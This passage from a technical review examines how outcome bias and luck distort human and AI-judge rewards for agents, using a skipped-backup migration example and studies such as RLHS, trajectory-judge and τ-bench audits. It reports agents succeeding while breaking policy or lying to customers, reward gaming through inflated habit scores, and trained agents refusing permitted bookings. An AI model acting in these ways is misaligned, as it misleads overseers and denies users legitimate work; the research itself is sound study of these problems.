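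### When raters choose by the result

Suppose a rater compares many pairs of trajectories, one that skips the backup and one that makes it, and always picks the one with the better result. The trajectory that skips the backup wins in 95% of the pairs. If the developer wants to score the decision before the migration runs, the reward model's input contains only the action. The best fit then scores skipping higher by log(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.9, even though skipping is worse by 0.45 on average.

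*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a general version of this. The paper uses "hidden context" for anything that influences the rater but is missing from the reward model's input. When there is hidden context, the standard fit ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option beats the others. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of them are too well off to want information about a grant for low-income students. A chatbot trained on the fitted reward model learns to leave the grant out, which helps most users slightly and hurts a few badly. The standard fit ranks skipping the backup higher for the same reason.

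They also show that fitting numerical scores by least squares recovers the average instead. If raters scored each migration by its return, the reward model would learn 0.45 for skipping and 0.9 for backing up. The rating scale would have to include −10.

This can go wrong even if only some raters choose by results. If those raters always pick the better result and the others always pick the better decision, skipping ranks higher once the result-based raters make more than about 53% of the choices.

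Including the result in the reward model's input helps only to a limited extent, because a rater who always picks the better result reveals that a fast migration beats a slow one and that both beat a lost database, but not by how much. The rater would make the same choices if losing the data scored −0.5, even though skipping would then be the right decision. Knox and colleagues use a similar example to prove that even an unlimited number of error-free choices based on partial return can't always identify the best policy. Choices based on regret can, because the rater's answer changes when the better decision changes.

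Raters' mistakes supply some of the missing information, since people confuse close results more often than distant ones. But under the formula above, a rater would pick a lost database over a backup only about once in 54,000 comparisons, so telling a loss of 10 from a loss of 20 would take far more comparisons than anyone collects.

Knox and colleagues tested this with simulated raters in small grid worlds, where some squares gave a high or a low reward with equal probability. Each reward model learned from 3,000 comparisons by a simulated rater that judged trajectories the way the model assumed, either by regret or by partial return. With the regret models, the resulting policy was near-optimal in all ten grids under every setting. With the partial return models, it failed in all ten when the two possible rewards were 1,000 and −50. When they were 100 and −1,000, it failed in all ten if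 the raters made no mistakes but succeeded in all ten if the raters made some.

### What people seem to choose by

These results show which kind of choice would be most useful, but real raters may not choose that way. To find out, Knox and colleagues had people watch a delivery van move around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost a dollar or two, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. After learning the rules, participants compared pairs of segments, mostly three moves long. The final data set had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

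| Theory | Average loss on held-out choices |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret fitted better than partial return, though neither theory predicted individual choices well. Regret's loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving the actual choice a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return. A more flexible formula, with separate weights for the starting value, the rewards and the final value, reached a loss of 0.55. It gave the starting value about half the weight that regret does.

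Reward models based on regret also led to near-optimal driving more often than those based on partial return when they had fewer than about 100 choices to learn from. With larger samples, both usually worked. The partial-return models depended on a special set of comparisons in which one segment ended early, and without them the resulting policy did far worse than random driving. Adding the same amount to every step's reward doesn't affect a comparison between segments of equal length, but it can make driving around forever give more total reward than arriving.

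The study provides little evidence about how people judge luck, because nothing in the task was random. Regret and change in expected return were therefore identical. The participants evidently considered where the van was heading as well as what it had earned so far, but the study didn't test whether they would have forgiven a good decision that turned out badly. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

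*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues, more optimistically, that people naturally compare a result with what else could have happened, and so often prefer a sound decision even when its payoff is lower. The surgery and gambling experiments suggest that people do this only partly, since the result affected ratings even when raters knew the odds.

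Comparing trajectories by regret is also hard for raters. *SP3O* (2026) argues that they must know or estimate the advantage of every action, which may be unrealistic in complicated environments. A rater who believes that only five migrations in a thousand fail will sincerely judge that skipping the backup was the better decision.

If raters do choose by regret, a developer who wrongly assumes partial return may still be fairly safe. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that the fitted "reward" is then an estimate of the advantage under the best policy. In the migration, it would be 0 for backing up and −0.45 for skipping, whatever happened afterwards, so the luck is already removed. Using this estimate as a reward leaves the best policy unchanged if the estimate is exact. Errors in it can give a positive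 total to a series of actions that leads back to where it started, and the agent can then repeat the series to collect that total again and again. The paper recommends simply choosing the action with the highest estimate. It also argues that the usual way of training chatbots on human choices makes more sense if one reads the reward model's score as an advantage.

### Changing what raters choose by

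A developer can also try to influence raters to choose as a given theory predicts. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of doing this in the delivery task. They counted a method as successful if the intended theory predicted the treated raters' choices better than it predicted those of an untreated group.

| What the raters got | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
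|---|---|---|
| The correct figure for each segment | Clear (p < 0.01) | Clear (p < 0.01) |
| Training in how to work it out | Clear (p < 0.01) | Clear (p < 0.01) |
| The same training, then a different task | Clear (p < 0.01) | None |
| A reworded question | Small (p < 0.05) | Small, not significant |

Showing raters the correct number requires knowing the rewards in advance, so it only proves that their choices can be influenced. Training raters is more practical, but those taught about regret had trouble applying the idea to a new game. They also reported more difficulty concentrating than those taught about partial return, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue. Regret training also had less room to improve raters' choices, because untrained raters' choices already matched regret fairly closely. Reward models learned from the trained raters' choices mostly led to better driving,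 except with partial return in the original task.

Rewording the question takes almost no effort. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?", and the version meant to encourage regret was "Which path reflects better decision-making?" A developer worried about luck would naturally ask the second question, so its weak effect is disappointing.

In another experiment, the van could enter a tunnel and come out of a different one at random, which was worth risking far from the destination but not close to it. Asking about decision-making again had no significant effect, and by one of the two measures the choices moved slightly away from regret. Asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was supposed to encourage choices by change in expected return, but it moved them significantly towards regret (p < 0.05), perhaps because it made people imagine setting out without knowing where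 the tunnel would lead. Each version had only ten raters, so the wording needs a larger test before anyone relies on it.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting both kinds of choice. Comparing results shows that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and comparing decisions shows that buying the ticket was a mistake. For the migration, comparing results would teach a reward model that a lost database is worse than a slow migration, and comparing decisions would teach it that skipping the backup isn't worth the risk.

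### What raters believe about the agent

Regret measures a decision against the best possible play and assumes that the agent will play optimally afterwards. A real agent may not. An expert could reasonably skip the backup and plan to repair any damage by hand, but the same plan could be reckless for a beginner. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the best policy in the formula with the policy that the rater believes the agent will follow.

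They tested whether such beliefs matter by showing some people a video of a self-driving car before asking them to compare clips. One group saw the car drive well, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. After filtering, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the one that saw no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence.

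In a simulation, Dandekar and colleagues varied how often an agent near a cliff moved at random and how often the simulated rater thought it did. When half the agent's moves were random, a rater who knew this produced an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for one who expected perfect control. For an agent with perfect control, a rater who expected half its moves to be random lowered the return from 7.9 to 3.5. Accurate beliefs usually led to the highest returns.

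They recommend telling raters about an agent's known limits, or regularly showing them its current behaviour. The second suggestion could let luck affect the ratings again. If one video can change how people judge later clips, seeing the agent lose a database once might make a rater too harsh on its next ten runs, and seeing a series of lucky runs might make the rater too lenient. Showing raters a representative sample of runs would be safer than showing them a single striking one.

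### Why raters may need to see consequences

Hiding the result protects raters from outcome bias, but they must then predict the consequences, and the agent may influence that prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a chatbot that advises shoppers. The chatbot can look up the features of three products, while the customer has to ask. A customer who needs an 8K television and hears that one of the three supports 8K will leave satisfied, even if the claim is false. Training on ratings given at that moment therefore rewards the chatbot for making products sound better than they are.

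Their remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), adds a step before the rating:

1. The customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy.
2. A language model simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering that the television isn't 8K.
3. The rater judges the conversation with this result in view.

The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so a false claim can't improve the simulated result. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation is partly wrong.

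For training, a large language model played the customer and the rater and produced 10,000 comparisons per task. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the customers' real benefit fell. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each shop with one of two trained chatbots. The benefit was −1 for a product that didn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price.

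| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots seemed equally good until people learned what they had bought. This is strong evidence against relying on first impressions, at least when the rater depends on the agent for the facts. The same danger exists in the migration if the agent reports that a backup is unnecessary and the rater cannot check.

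But the shopping task contains little luck. Whether a television has an 8K screen doesn't depend on chance, so the result is fair evidence about the advice. In the migration, simulating one result per run would bring back the original problem, because skipping would still win 95% of the comparisons. The theory behind RLHS averages the customer's benefit over many simulated futures, whereas choices between pairs reflect only how often each side wins.

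### Showing several results for each decision

The two concerns seem compatible if raters see many simulated results of the same decision. A rater might compare 100 migrations without a backup, about five of which lose the data, with 100 slightly slower migrations with a backup, all of which succeed. The rater would see the consequences, and no single lucky result could settle the choice. This is an inference from the separate findings, since none of these studies tried it with human raters.

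In the migration, the rater wouldn't need to see very many results. If the rater picks the side with the better average, skipping still wins 66% of the comparisons with eight results per side, because the sample often contains no failure. It wins just under half with 14 and only 8% with 50. But if one migration in a thousand fails and a failure costs 1,000 points, the rater would need about 700 results before skipping lost most comparisons. Nobody would read that many, so the developer would have to state the failure rate instead. The rate has to be right whether the developer states it or shows results, and a language model asked to simulate a migration may get it wrong.

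People may also misjudge a set of results. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*. They simulated 50 results for each of a robot's possible moves among pedestrians, then had artificial raters compare the moves. Some raters weighed results by their true probabilities, while others followed cumulative prospect theory, a model of human choice in which people give rare events too much weight and feel losses more strongly than gains. A reward model that allowed for this distortion chose better moves than one that assumed true probabilities when the raters followed prospect theory, but did worse when the raters used true probabilities.

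With the standard settings for losses, raters would give a 5% risk about the weight of a 12% one, which would strengthen the case for a backup. But they would treat a 0.5% risk as about 4%, and so insist on backups that aren't worth making. Accounting for this distortion when fitting the reward model could correct the problem, provided that real raters distort probabilities as the theory predicts. Tung and colleagues have not yet checked this with people.

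## How results sway AI judges

Developers can ask a language model to judge an agent's trajectory instead of training a reward model on human choices. The judge's prompt contains the task, a record of what the agent did, and scoring instructions. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, judges rated five qualities of an agent's work from 1 to 5 and added an overall score from 0 to 100.

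The developer decides what goes in the record, which can include the agent's steps, its final reply, the verdict of an automatic test and a reference answer. In the migration, a judge can notice that the agent never made a backup if it reads the steps, but not if it reads only "Migration complete". If the judge also reads "test passed: all data present", it may give the agent a higher score because the gamble succeeded.

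### Detecting a fault or just flagging often

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a test in which the correct judgment is always known. A script plays a customer-support agent that handles refund requests without mistakes. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, checks eligibility, pays the refund or escalates the case, and replies. A program then changes one step and reruns the episode. The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six kinds of fault.

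Four of the six kinds leave the final reply unchanged. One of these is paying a refund without checking eligibility. If the customer was owed the full price, the payment is still correct, much as an agent can skip the backup and still deliver an intact database.

A judge with 14 billion parameters read only the customer's request and the final reply, so it could not see faults that don't affect the reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the corresponding clean runs exactly as often. It was more likely to flag some situations than others. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the order was too old, not refundable or someone else's.

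Mohammadi therefore proposes paired discrimination, which compares each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

Δ = (1/N) Σᵢ [y(τᵢ) − y(τᵢ⁰)]

Here τᵢ is a faulty run, τᵢ⁰ is its clean original, N is the number of pairs, and y is 1 if the judge flags the run and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect judge has Δ = 1, while one that flags every run has Δ = 0, even though it catches every fault. A smaller judge, with 8 billion parameters, flagged 397 of the 400 runs and caught 99% of the faults, but its Δ was −0.01.

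The measure is especially useful for faults hidden by a good result. The reply-only judge's Δ was only 0.05 for faults that left the outcome correct, although it flagged 45% of them. The flag rate alone could lead a developer to overestimate how well the judge detects these faults.

When the same 14-billion-parameter model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults that don't affect the reply and none of the 100 clean runs. With only 100 clean runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. The instructions also mattered. In a later session, a judge that saw every step but had instructions to assess only the reply reached a Δ of 0.69 on these faults, compared with 1.00 for the judge that checked each step.

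The step-checking judge had a weakness too. It caught only nine of 50 runs in which the agent followed the procedure but added an invented promise to its reply, such as having cancelled a subscription that nobody had mentioned. Eight of those nine used the same sentence about a voucher.

The step-checking judge's perfect record on the other faults probably won't carry over to real agents either. Mohammadi also had a language model act as the agent for 60 episodes. A rule-based checker found faults in 13, all cases of stopping too early. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of the 13 and 4 of the other 47. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, because stopping early changes the reply, but also 18 of the other 47. A judge needs access to the steps to catch a skipped backup, but may still miss it.

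### What the verdict adds

Yan and colleagues tested whether knowing the result helps an AI judge, using agents that wrote tests for 158 known bugs in seven Python projects. A good test fails while the bug is present and passes once a developer has fixed it. The agents had only the unfixed code, so they could check only that the test failed.

Each attempt got a visible verdict and a hidden one. To pass the visible check, the submitted test had to run and fail on the unfixed code. To pass the hidden check, it had to pass twice on the fixed code and still fail after an unrelated change to the unfixed code. Of 1,255 attempts, 722 passed the visible check, but only 208 passed the hidden one. Most of the 722 tests failed on the unfixed code for reasons unrelated to the bug.

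The main judge was Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. Yan and colleagues evaluated its scores by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attempt that passed the hidden check scores higher than a randomly chosen one that didn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| What the judge saw | AUC | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory only | 0.728 | |
| Trajectory and the correct fix | 0.744 | +0.016 (−0.012 to 0.043) |
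| Trajectory and the visible verdict | 0.831 | +0.103 (0.061 to 0.149) |
| Trajectory without the tools' outputs | 0.718 | −0.010 (−0.070 to 0.050) |

The verdict made a large difference, but the reference answer made little or none, even though Yan and colleagues had expected it to be the dangerous leak. A 14-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before scoring also gained 0.071 from the verdict.

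The higher AUC doesn't show that the judge understood the trajectories better. All 208 good tests are among the 722 that failed on the unfixed code, so a judge given the verdict can dismiss the other 533 attempts without reading them. By my calculation, a judge that gave all 722 one score and the rest a lower one would have an AUC of about 0.75, which is higher than Qwen3-32B achieved by reading the trajectories without the verdict.

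A developer can also add the verdict after the judge has scored the agent without seeing it. A simple statistical model that combined this blind score with the verdict reached an AUC of 0.820, nearly as high as the informed judge's 0.831. Adding the informed score to a model that already had the blind score, the verdict and their interactions brought no clear improvement (−0.005 to 0.027). Telling the judge the verdict therefore gains the developer almost nothing and makes it impossible to see how much of the score comes from the agent's conduct. It also means the result counts twice if the developer adds a separate reward for it.

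The blind score can still help a developer who already knows the verdict and the cost of the attempt. Adding Qwen3-32B's blind score raised the AUC from 0.826 to 0.876. Scores from four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters, including the one that reasoned first, added between 0.014 and 0.023, and none of these gains was clearly different from zero. Size seems to matter more than model family, because Gemma-3-27B, which is from a different family, added 0.049.

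Eight simple counts, such as how many files the agent read and how often it ran a test, could provide most of the gain without a judge. Including them reduced Qwen3-32B's contribution from 0.050 to 0.020. The blind score was most useful when the verdict couldn't show whether an attempt would pass the hidden check. Among the 722 attempts with a failing test, 42% of those with above-median scores passed the hidden check, compared with 17% of the rest.

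This task involved almost no luck. Repeating the hidden check gave the same answer every time, and the verdicts the judge saw were always true. The experiment therefore shows that a verdict can determine a judge's score, but not how harshly the judge would score a good decision that ended badly by chance.

### When later events correct the judge

Hiding what happened next also has a drawback, because the purpose of a step may become clear only later. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* using ALFWorld, the simulated household. Their main judge was Jev, a decision model that answers a question with a probability instead of text. They asked Jev whether each action had helped achieve the goal. They gave Jev the record either up to that action or to the end of the episode, without any label showing whether the agent had succeeded.

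In one episode, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the mug away cold, took it out again, heated it and put it back. Jev's scores for some of these steps changed as it saw more of the record:

| Step | Up to the action | With its immediate effect | Whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks around a second time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Puts the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
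| Goes to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Opens the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Heats the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

At first, Jev scored putting the cold mug away higher than opening the microwave. Showing it the immediate effect made this mistake worse, and only showing it the later steps corrected it. The score for putting the cold mug away fell and the score for the pointless second look stayed low, so Jev wasn't just crediting every step of a successful episode.

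The averages are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues collected decisions where the agent could either do an easy part of the task too early or start on the part that had to come first. In the runs that succeeded, Jev's average score for the agent's first action rose from 0.41 to 0.59 when Jev saw the whole run, but part of that rise could be credit for the success itself.

How much the ending affects the scores depends on what the judge is asked. Liu and colleagues also asked Jev, again showing it the whole episode, whether the task would succeed after each action. Actions that completed part of the task scored 0.63 on average, and actions that changed nothing scored 0.58. These averages were close because the answer is the same for every step of an episode. When Jev was asked whether the action had helped, the averages were 0.66 and 0.30.

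The better question also improved training results. A small model trained with the outcome reward alone completed 72.8% of ALFWorld tasks. Adding these scores raised that to 78.3% when Jev was given only the record up to each action, and to 82.9% when it was given whole episodes.

But ALFWorld's microwave reliably heats a mug, so the later steps revealed something a competent agent would have known beforehand. In the migration, the later steps mostly show whether the agent was lucky. In 95% of runs, a judge that sees the whole episode can truthfully answer that skipping the backup helped, just as an exact counterfactual would show. "Was this a good decision given what the agent knew?" is a safer question, though Liu and colleagues didn't test it.

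Decision models are cheap enough to score every step, but irrelevant details easily sway them. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested eight of them, including Jev, and found each biased in three to eight of twelve tests. Rewriting the better of two answers in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. An agent that has just lost a customer's database will probably apologise, so a bad result might affect the score through the tone of the reply as well as its content.

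### Direct tests of hindsight bias

Jhang (2026) ran an experiment much like Fischhoff's on recent language models in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. It used 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible consequences. Jhang first asked a model to estimate how likely each consequence was. In separate sessions, Jhang told the model that one of them had happened and asked it to estimate, from the situation alone, how likely that consequence would have seemed beforehand.

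Fischhoff's students overrated the reported outcome even when told to set the result aside. The models had a similar instruction, but their estimates moved slightly the other way. Gemini 3.8 Flash lowered its estimate for the reported consequence by 1.9 points at its low reasoning setting and by 4.0 points at its high setting. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also gave lower estimates. Jhang doesn't identify a cause, though the models may have overcorrected. Jhang also notes that the situations come from a public data set, which the models may have seen in training.

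The instruction had some effect. Without it, Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates were 3.9 points higher, but still averaged at most about two points above its original estimates. For Gemini 3.8 Flash at the high setting, the instruction made a difference of only 0.9 points.

These results are encouraging, but judging a one-sentence situation is very different from judging a long record. Jhang cites a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues that compared language models' judgments of clinical timelines and did find shifts consistent with hindsight bias. Jhang also cites forecasting research that found limits to how well models can simulate ignorance of later events.

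Recorded results of similar cases can have a much larger effect. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, asked language models to approve or deny refunds and claims under written policies. Each model also saw three past cases that were nearly identical to the new one, each marked with a decision. In one case, a customer wanted a refund for a game after three hours of play, but the policy guaranteed refunds only for less than two hours. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in none of six tries when the past cases were marked "deny", and in all six when the same cases were marked "approve".

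Yao and colleagues chose requests that were close calls for DeepSeek. Across three models, changing the recorded decisions raised approvals by about 30 to 55 percentage points. In a separate run with DeepSeek, the effect was 43 points when the past cases were near-copies of the request and 9 points when they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy.

The finding concerns recorded decisions rather than lucky results, but it is still a reason to avoid judging several runs in one prompt. If a judge sees eight nearly identical attempts at the same migration, and three that skipped the backup are labeled "success", it may well become more lenient towards a fourth that also skipped it. Removing the labels may not be enough, because the facts of the past cases also affected the decisions. With no decisions recorded, DeepSeek approved 26 percentage points less often beside cases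 that deserved approval than beside cases that deserved denial. It is safer to judge each run in a separate session.

None of these experiments measures outcome bias itself, but *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* measured it in 62 supervisors of trainee doctors. The supervisors read cases whose final sentence described either a good or a bad outcome, and rated the trainees' decisions 6.26 out of 10 on average after good outcomes and 5.25 after bad ones.

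### Scoring blind, then revealing the result

A developer can run the same test on an AI judge before relying on it. The developer takes one record of a migration without a backup and writes two endings for it, one where the data survive and one where they are lost. The judge scores each version in a separate session. Any difference between the scores is outcome bias, as long as neither ending reveals something the agent could have known. Language models suit this test better than people do, because the first score doesn't carry over into a new session.

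Paired discrimination can be applied to luck by changing either the decision or the result while keeping the other fixed. Only a change in the decision should change the score. Suppose a judge gives 7 out of 10 to a run with a backup, 8 to a clean migration without one, and 1 to a migration without one that lost the data. Losing the data lowers the score by 7 points, while skipping the backup raises it by 1 when it should lower it. Since 95% of migrations succeed, an agent that skips the backup would average 7.65, more than the 7 it would get for making one.

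If a judge fails the test, or if the developer prefers not to take the risk, the judge can score each decision before it learns the result, as a human rater can:

1. The developer ends the record just after the agent chooses an action and before its effect appears.
2. The judge scores the decision, and the program stores the score.
3. In a new session, the judge sees the rest of the episode and scores the same decision again.
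4. The program compares the two scores, separately for episodes that ended well and episodes that ended badly.
5. Where the scores differ a lot, the judge or a person looks for a reason that the agent could have known at the time.

The last step lets the judge correct its first score with hindsight. That score was too generous and should fall if the later record shows that a damaged index was already recorded in an early log entry, but it should stand if the record shows only that the migration broke. A judge is rewarding luck when its scores rise after most good endings and fall after most bad ones without a reason of this kind.

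*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) divides the work in a similar way when it audits medical decisions by AI systems. The main evaluation judges each decision as of the time the system made it. A separate check has access to the later evidence but doesn't score clinical quality, and only records whether the system invented a fact or relied on evidence that wasn't available yet. Each piece of evidence has a random four-character code, so a system that cites the code of a later test result has clearly used hindsight. A developer could label the steps of an agent's record in the same way to see which later events a judge relied on when it changed its score.

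Removing the stated result from a case doesn't always hide it from the judge. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) compared case summaries from medical benchmarks with reconstructions of what doctors knew when the patient arrived. Language models found the diagnosis much more easily from the summaries, and disease names didn't fully explain the advantage. Someone who knows the outcome chooses different details and words to describe a case. A judge should therefore read the agent's original steps up to the decision, rather than a summary that the agent or another model wrote afterwards.

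The procedure needs at least two calls to the judge for every decision it scores, and none of these studies tested the whole procedure. A blind judge can also misjudge the risk, as a human rater can. If the agent knew the true failure rate, the developer can put it in the judge's prompt. If the agent didn't know it, the judge should assess whether the agent made a reasonable effort to find out.

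## Scoring the conduct as well as the result

A developer who can judge how an agent behaved can include that judgment in the reward. The benefit depends on how often agents reach the right result through bad conduct. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) measures how often this happens on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which the agent must follow a written policy.

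### How often success hides bad conduct

τ-bench's own grader looks mainly at the final state of the database. Cao and colleagues had three agents attempt each airline and retail task four times. GPT-5 then read the full record of each run and applied six checks:

- Did the agent's actions obey the policy?
- Was what it told the customer about the policy true?
- Did it do what it said it had done?
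- Did it report prices, dates and other data correctly?
- Did it respect the customer's stated wishes?
- Did it answer every direct question?

The benchmark's verdict U and the six checks I₁ to I₆ each equal 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The stricter score is their product, U′ = U × I₁ × I₂ × … × I₆, so a single failure makes it zero.

| Agent and tasks | Success rate | After the six checks | Success in all four trials | After the six checks |
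|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% |

Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes were corrupt by this standard. Mistral did better than Kimi on the retail tasks before the checks and worse after them.

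These figures rely on an AI judge, GPT-5, which was also one of the agents being judged. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that the judge had marked as corrupt successes and agreed with it on 124. That is good evidence that the violations were real, but because they read only flagged runs, their review can't show how many violations the judge missed.

Some runs succeeded only because of how the simulator behaved. In one airline task, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that the policy didn't allow the agent to cancel. The agent correctly refused and offered a new flight for $186. The simulated customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never got a turn to make the booking. The run received full marks because the grader checked for an unchanged database. If the agent had made the booking, which the policy allowed, it would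 have scored zero.

The share of corrupt successes also depends heavily on what counts as a violation. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) used a language model to extract rules from agents' instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one rule in 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score on τ²-bench. But the most common violation, 449 of the 723 they counted in that model's runs, was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which few customers would mind.

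At the other extreme, *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) checked τ²-bench airline runs with rules written as code. Only 10 of one model's 189 successful runs broke a rule, as did 17 of another model's 98. Yu's rules cover only the agent's tool calls, whereas many of the violations that Cao and colleagues found were false statements to customers, which don't change the database.

### Rule-breaking and luck

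Corrupt success and lucky success overlap, but they aren't the same. In one of the airline runs, Kimi changed a reservation correctly but told the customer that the flight left at 5 pm when it left at 11 pm. The grader doesn't check what the agent says about departure times, so the same mistake would pass every time, without any luck. Luck did matter in the unfinished booking, where the agent's full marks depended on when the customer happened to stop talking.

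An agent that skips a required check and still gets the right result has both broken a rule and been lucky. Sharma and colleagues found seven instances in which o4-mini changed a customer's account without first verifying the customer's identity. If the caller was the real account holder, the database still ended up correct. The migration is another example if the agent's instructions require a backup. If they don't, skipping the backup is a bad gamble that breaks no rule, so checking the agent against a list of rules won't catch it.

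More training won't fix a violation that never affects the graded result, whereas luck averages out over enough attempts if the reward weights losses properly. For example, if every simulated customer is genuine, an agent can skip the identity check in a million training runs without a single bad result, and then do real harm once it meets a fraudster.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose a judge gives each run a conduct score s between 0 and 1. The developer can

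1. add it to the return with some weight λ, so that the reward is G + λs,
2. multiply the return by it, so that the reward is G × s, or
3. reject any run with unacceptable conduct, giving it a fixed low score whatever its result.

The table applies these to the migration. A run gets a conduct score of 1 if it makes a backup and 0.4 if it skips it. The weight is 0.5, and rejected runs score 0.

| Reward | Made a backup | Skipped, migration worked | Skipped, data lost |
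|---|---|---|---|
| Result only | 0.9 | 1.0 | −10 |
| Added | 1.4 | 1.2 | −9.8 |
| Multiplied | 0.9 | 0.4 | −4 |
| Rejected | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

With all three, making a backup scores higher than skipping it, even when skipping it does no harm. The agent can therefore learn to make backups even if no migration fails during training, which it couldn't learn from a reward based on results alone. This works only if the judge scores the decision without being influenced by the result.

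However, multiplying also cuts the penalty for losing the data from 10 to 4, and rejection removes it entirely, so an agent that has already broken a rule has little or no reason to limit the damage. Giving rejected runs the worst possible score would at least ensure that an agent never gains by breaking a rule, but it would penalize a minor slip as heavily as a lost database. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by the risk they create.

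Adding the score creates a different problem, because the agent can earn it without finishing the task. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent with an added score for good working habits, such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on its progress. After the thirtieth update, the habits score kept rising while the results score fell, probably because the agent spent so many turns inspecting and reflecting that it had too few left for editing. Reducing the weight of the habits score to zero between the twentieth and thirtieth updates reversed most of the decline. The average result across three types of task was 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 from training on results alone. If the migration used the same schedule, the agent would again be training on lucky results by the end.

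Another fix is to reward good conduct only when the result is right. In *H²R* (2026), a model trained this way solved 45.7% of maths problems, compared with 39.1% when the scores for conduct and result were added together. Without the condition, 34.2% of wrong answers got high scores for their reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that an agent had been raising its reward by getting worse at its task, and that the same condition stopped this. It also warns that the condition fails on very hard tasks, because an agent that almost never succeeds almost never gets credit for good conduct.

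In maths, a wrong answer means there was a mistake in the work, but an agent can do everything right and still fail. If it picks the more reliable of two tools and that tool breaks, it gets no credit for the good choice under this condition, so the conduct score also depends partly on luck.

### Rejecting runs that break a rule

Yu tested rejection on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks in which malicious instructions are hidden in the data the agent reads. Under one rule, the agent may email only people the user has named. Before training, the agent, Qwen3-8B, broke a rule in 37.2% of test runs. Imitating its own successful runs reduced this to 30.8%, and imitating only those that broke no rule reduced it to 28.8%.

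Rejection added so little because most successful runs already followed the rules. Only 71 of 570 successful training runs broke one, and in 26 of those, the checker flagged something the user had requested. Most violations were in failed runs, which imitation discards anyway.

Using the violations as negative examples worked much better. Yu paired clean successes with runs that broke a rule, cut off each bad run just after the forbidden action, and trained the agent to prefer the clean run. The violation rate fell to 10.3%. When the negative examples were failed runs without violations, the rate stayed at 31.9%, so the improvement came from showing the agent the forbidden actions.

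Part of the improvement came from the agent avoiding actions it could have carried out improperly. On the travel tasks, it stopped creating calendar events even when the user wanted one, and its success rate fell from 33.3% to 16.7%. In a similar experiment on τ²-bench, the trained agent made no changes to any booking in 60 conversations. It still passed 31.7% of them, presumably because some customers ask for things the agent should refuse.

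### Trade-R1: judging the reasoning behind a trade

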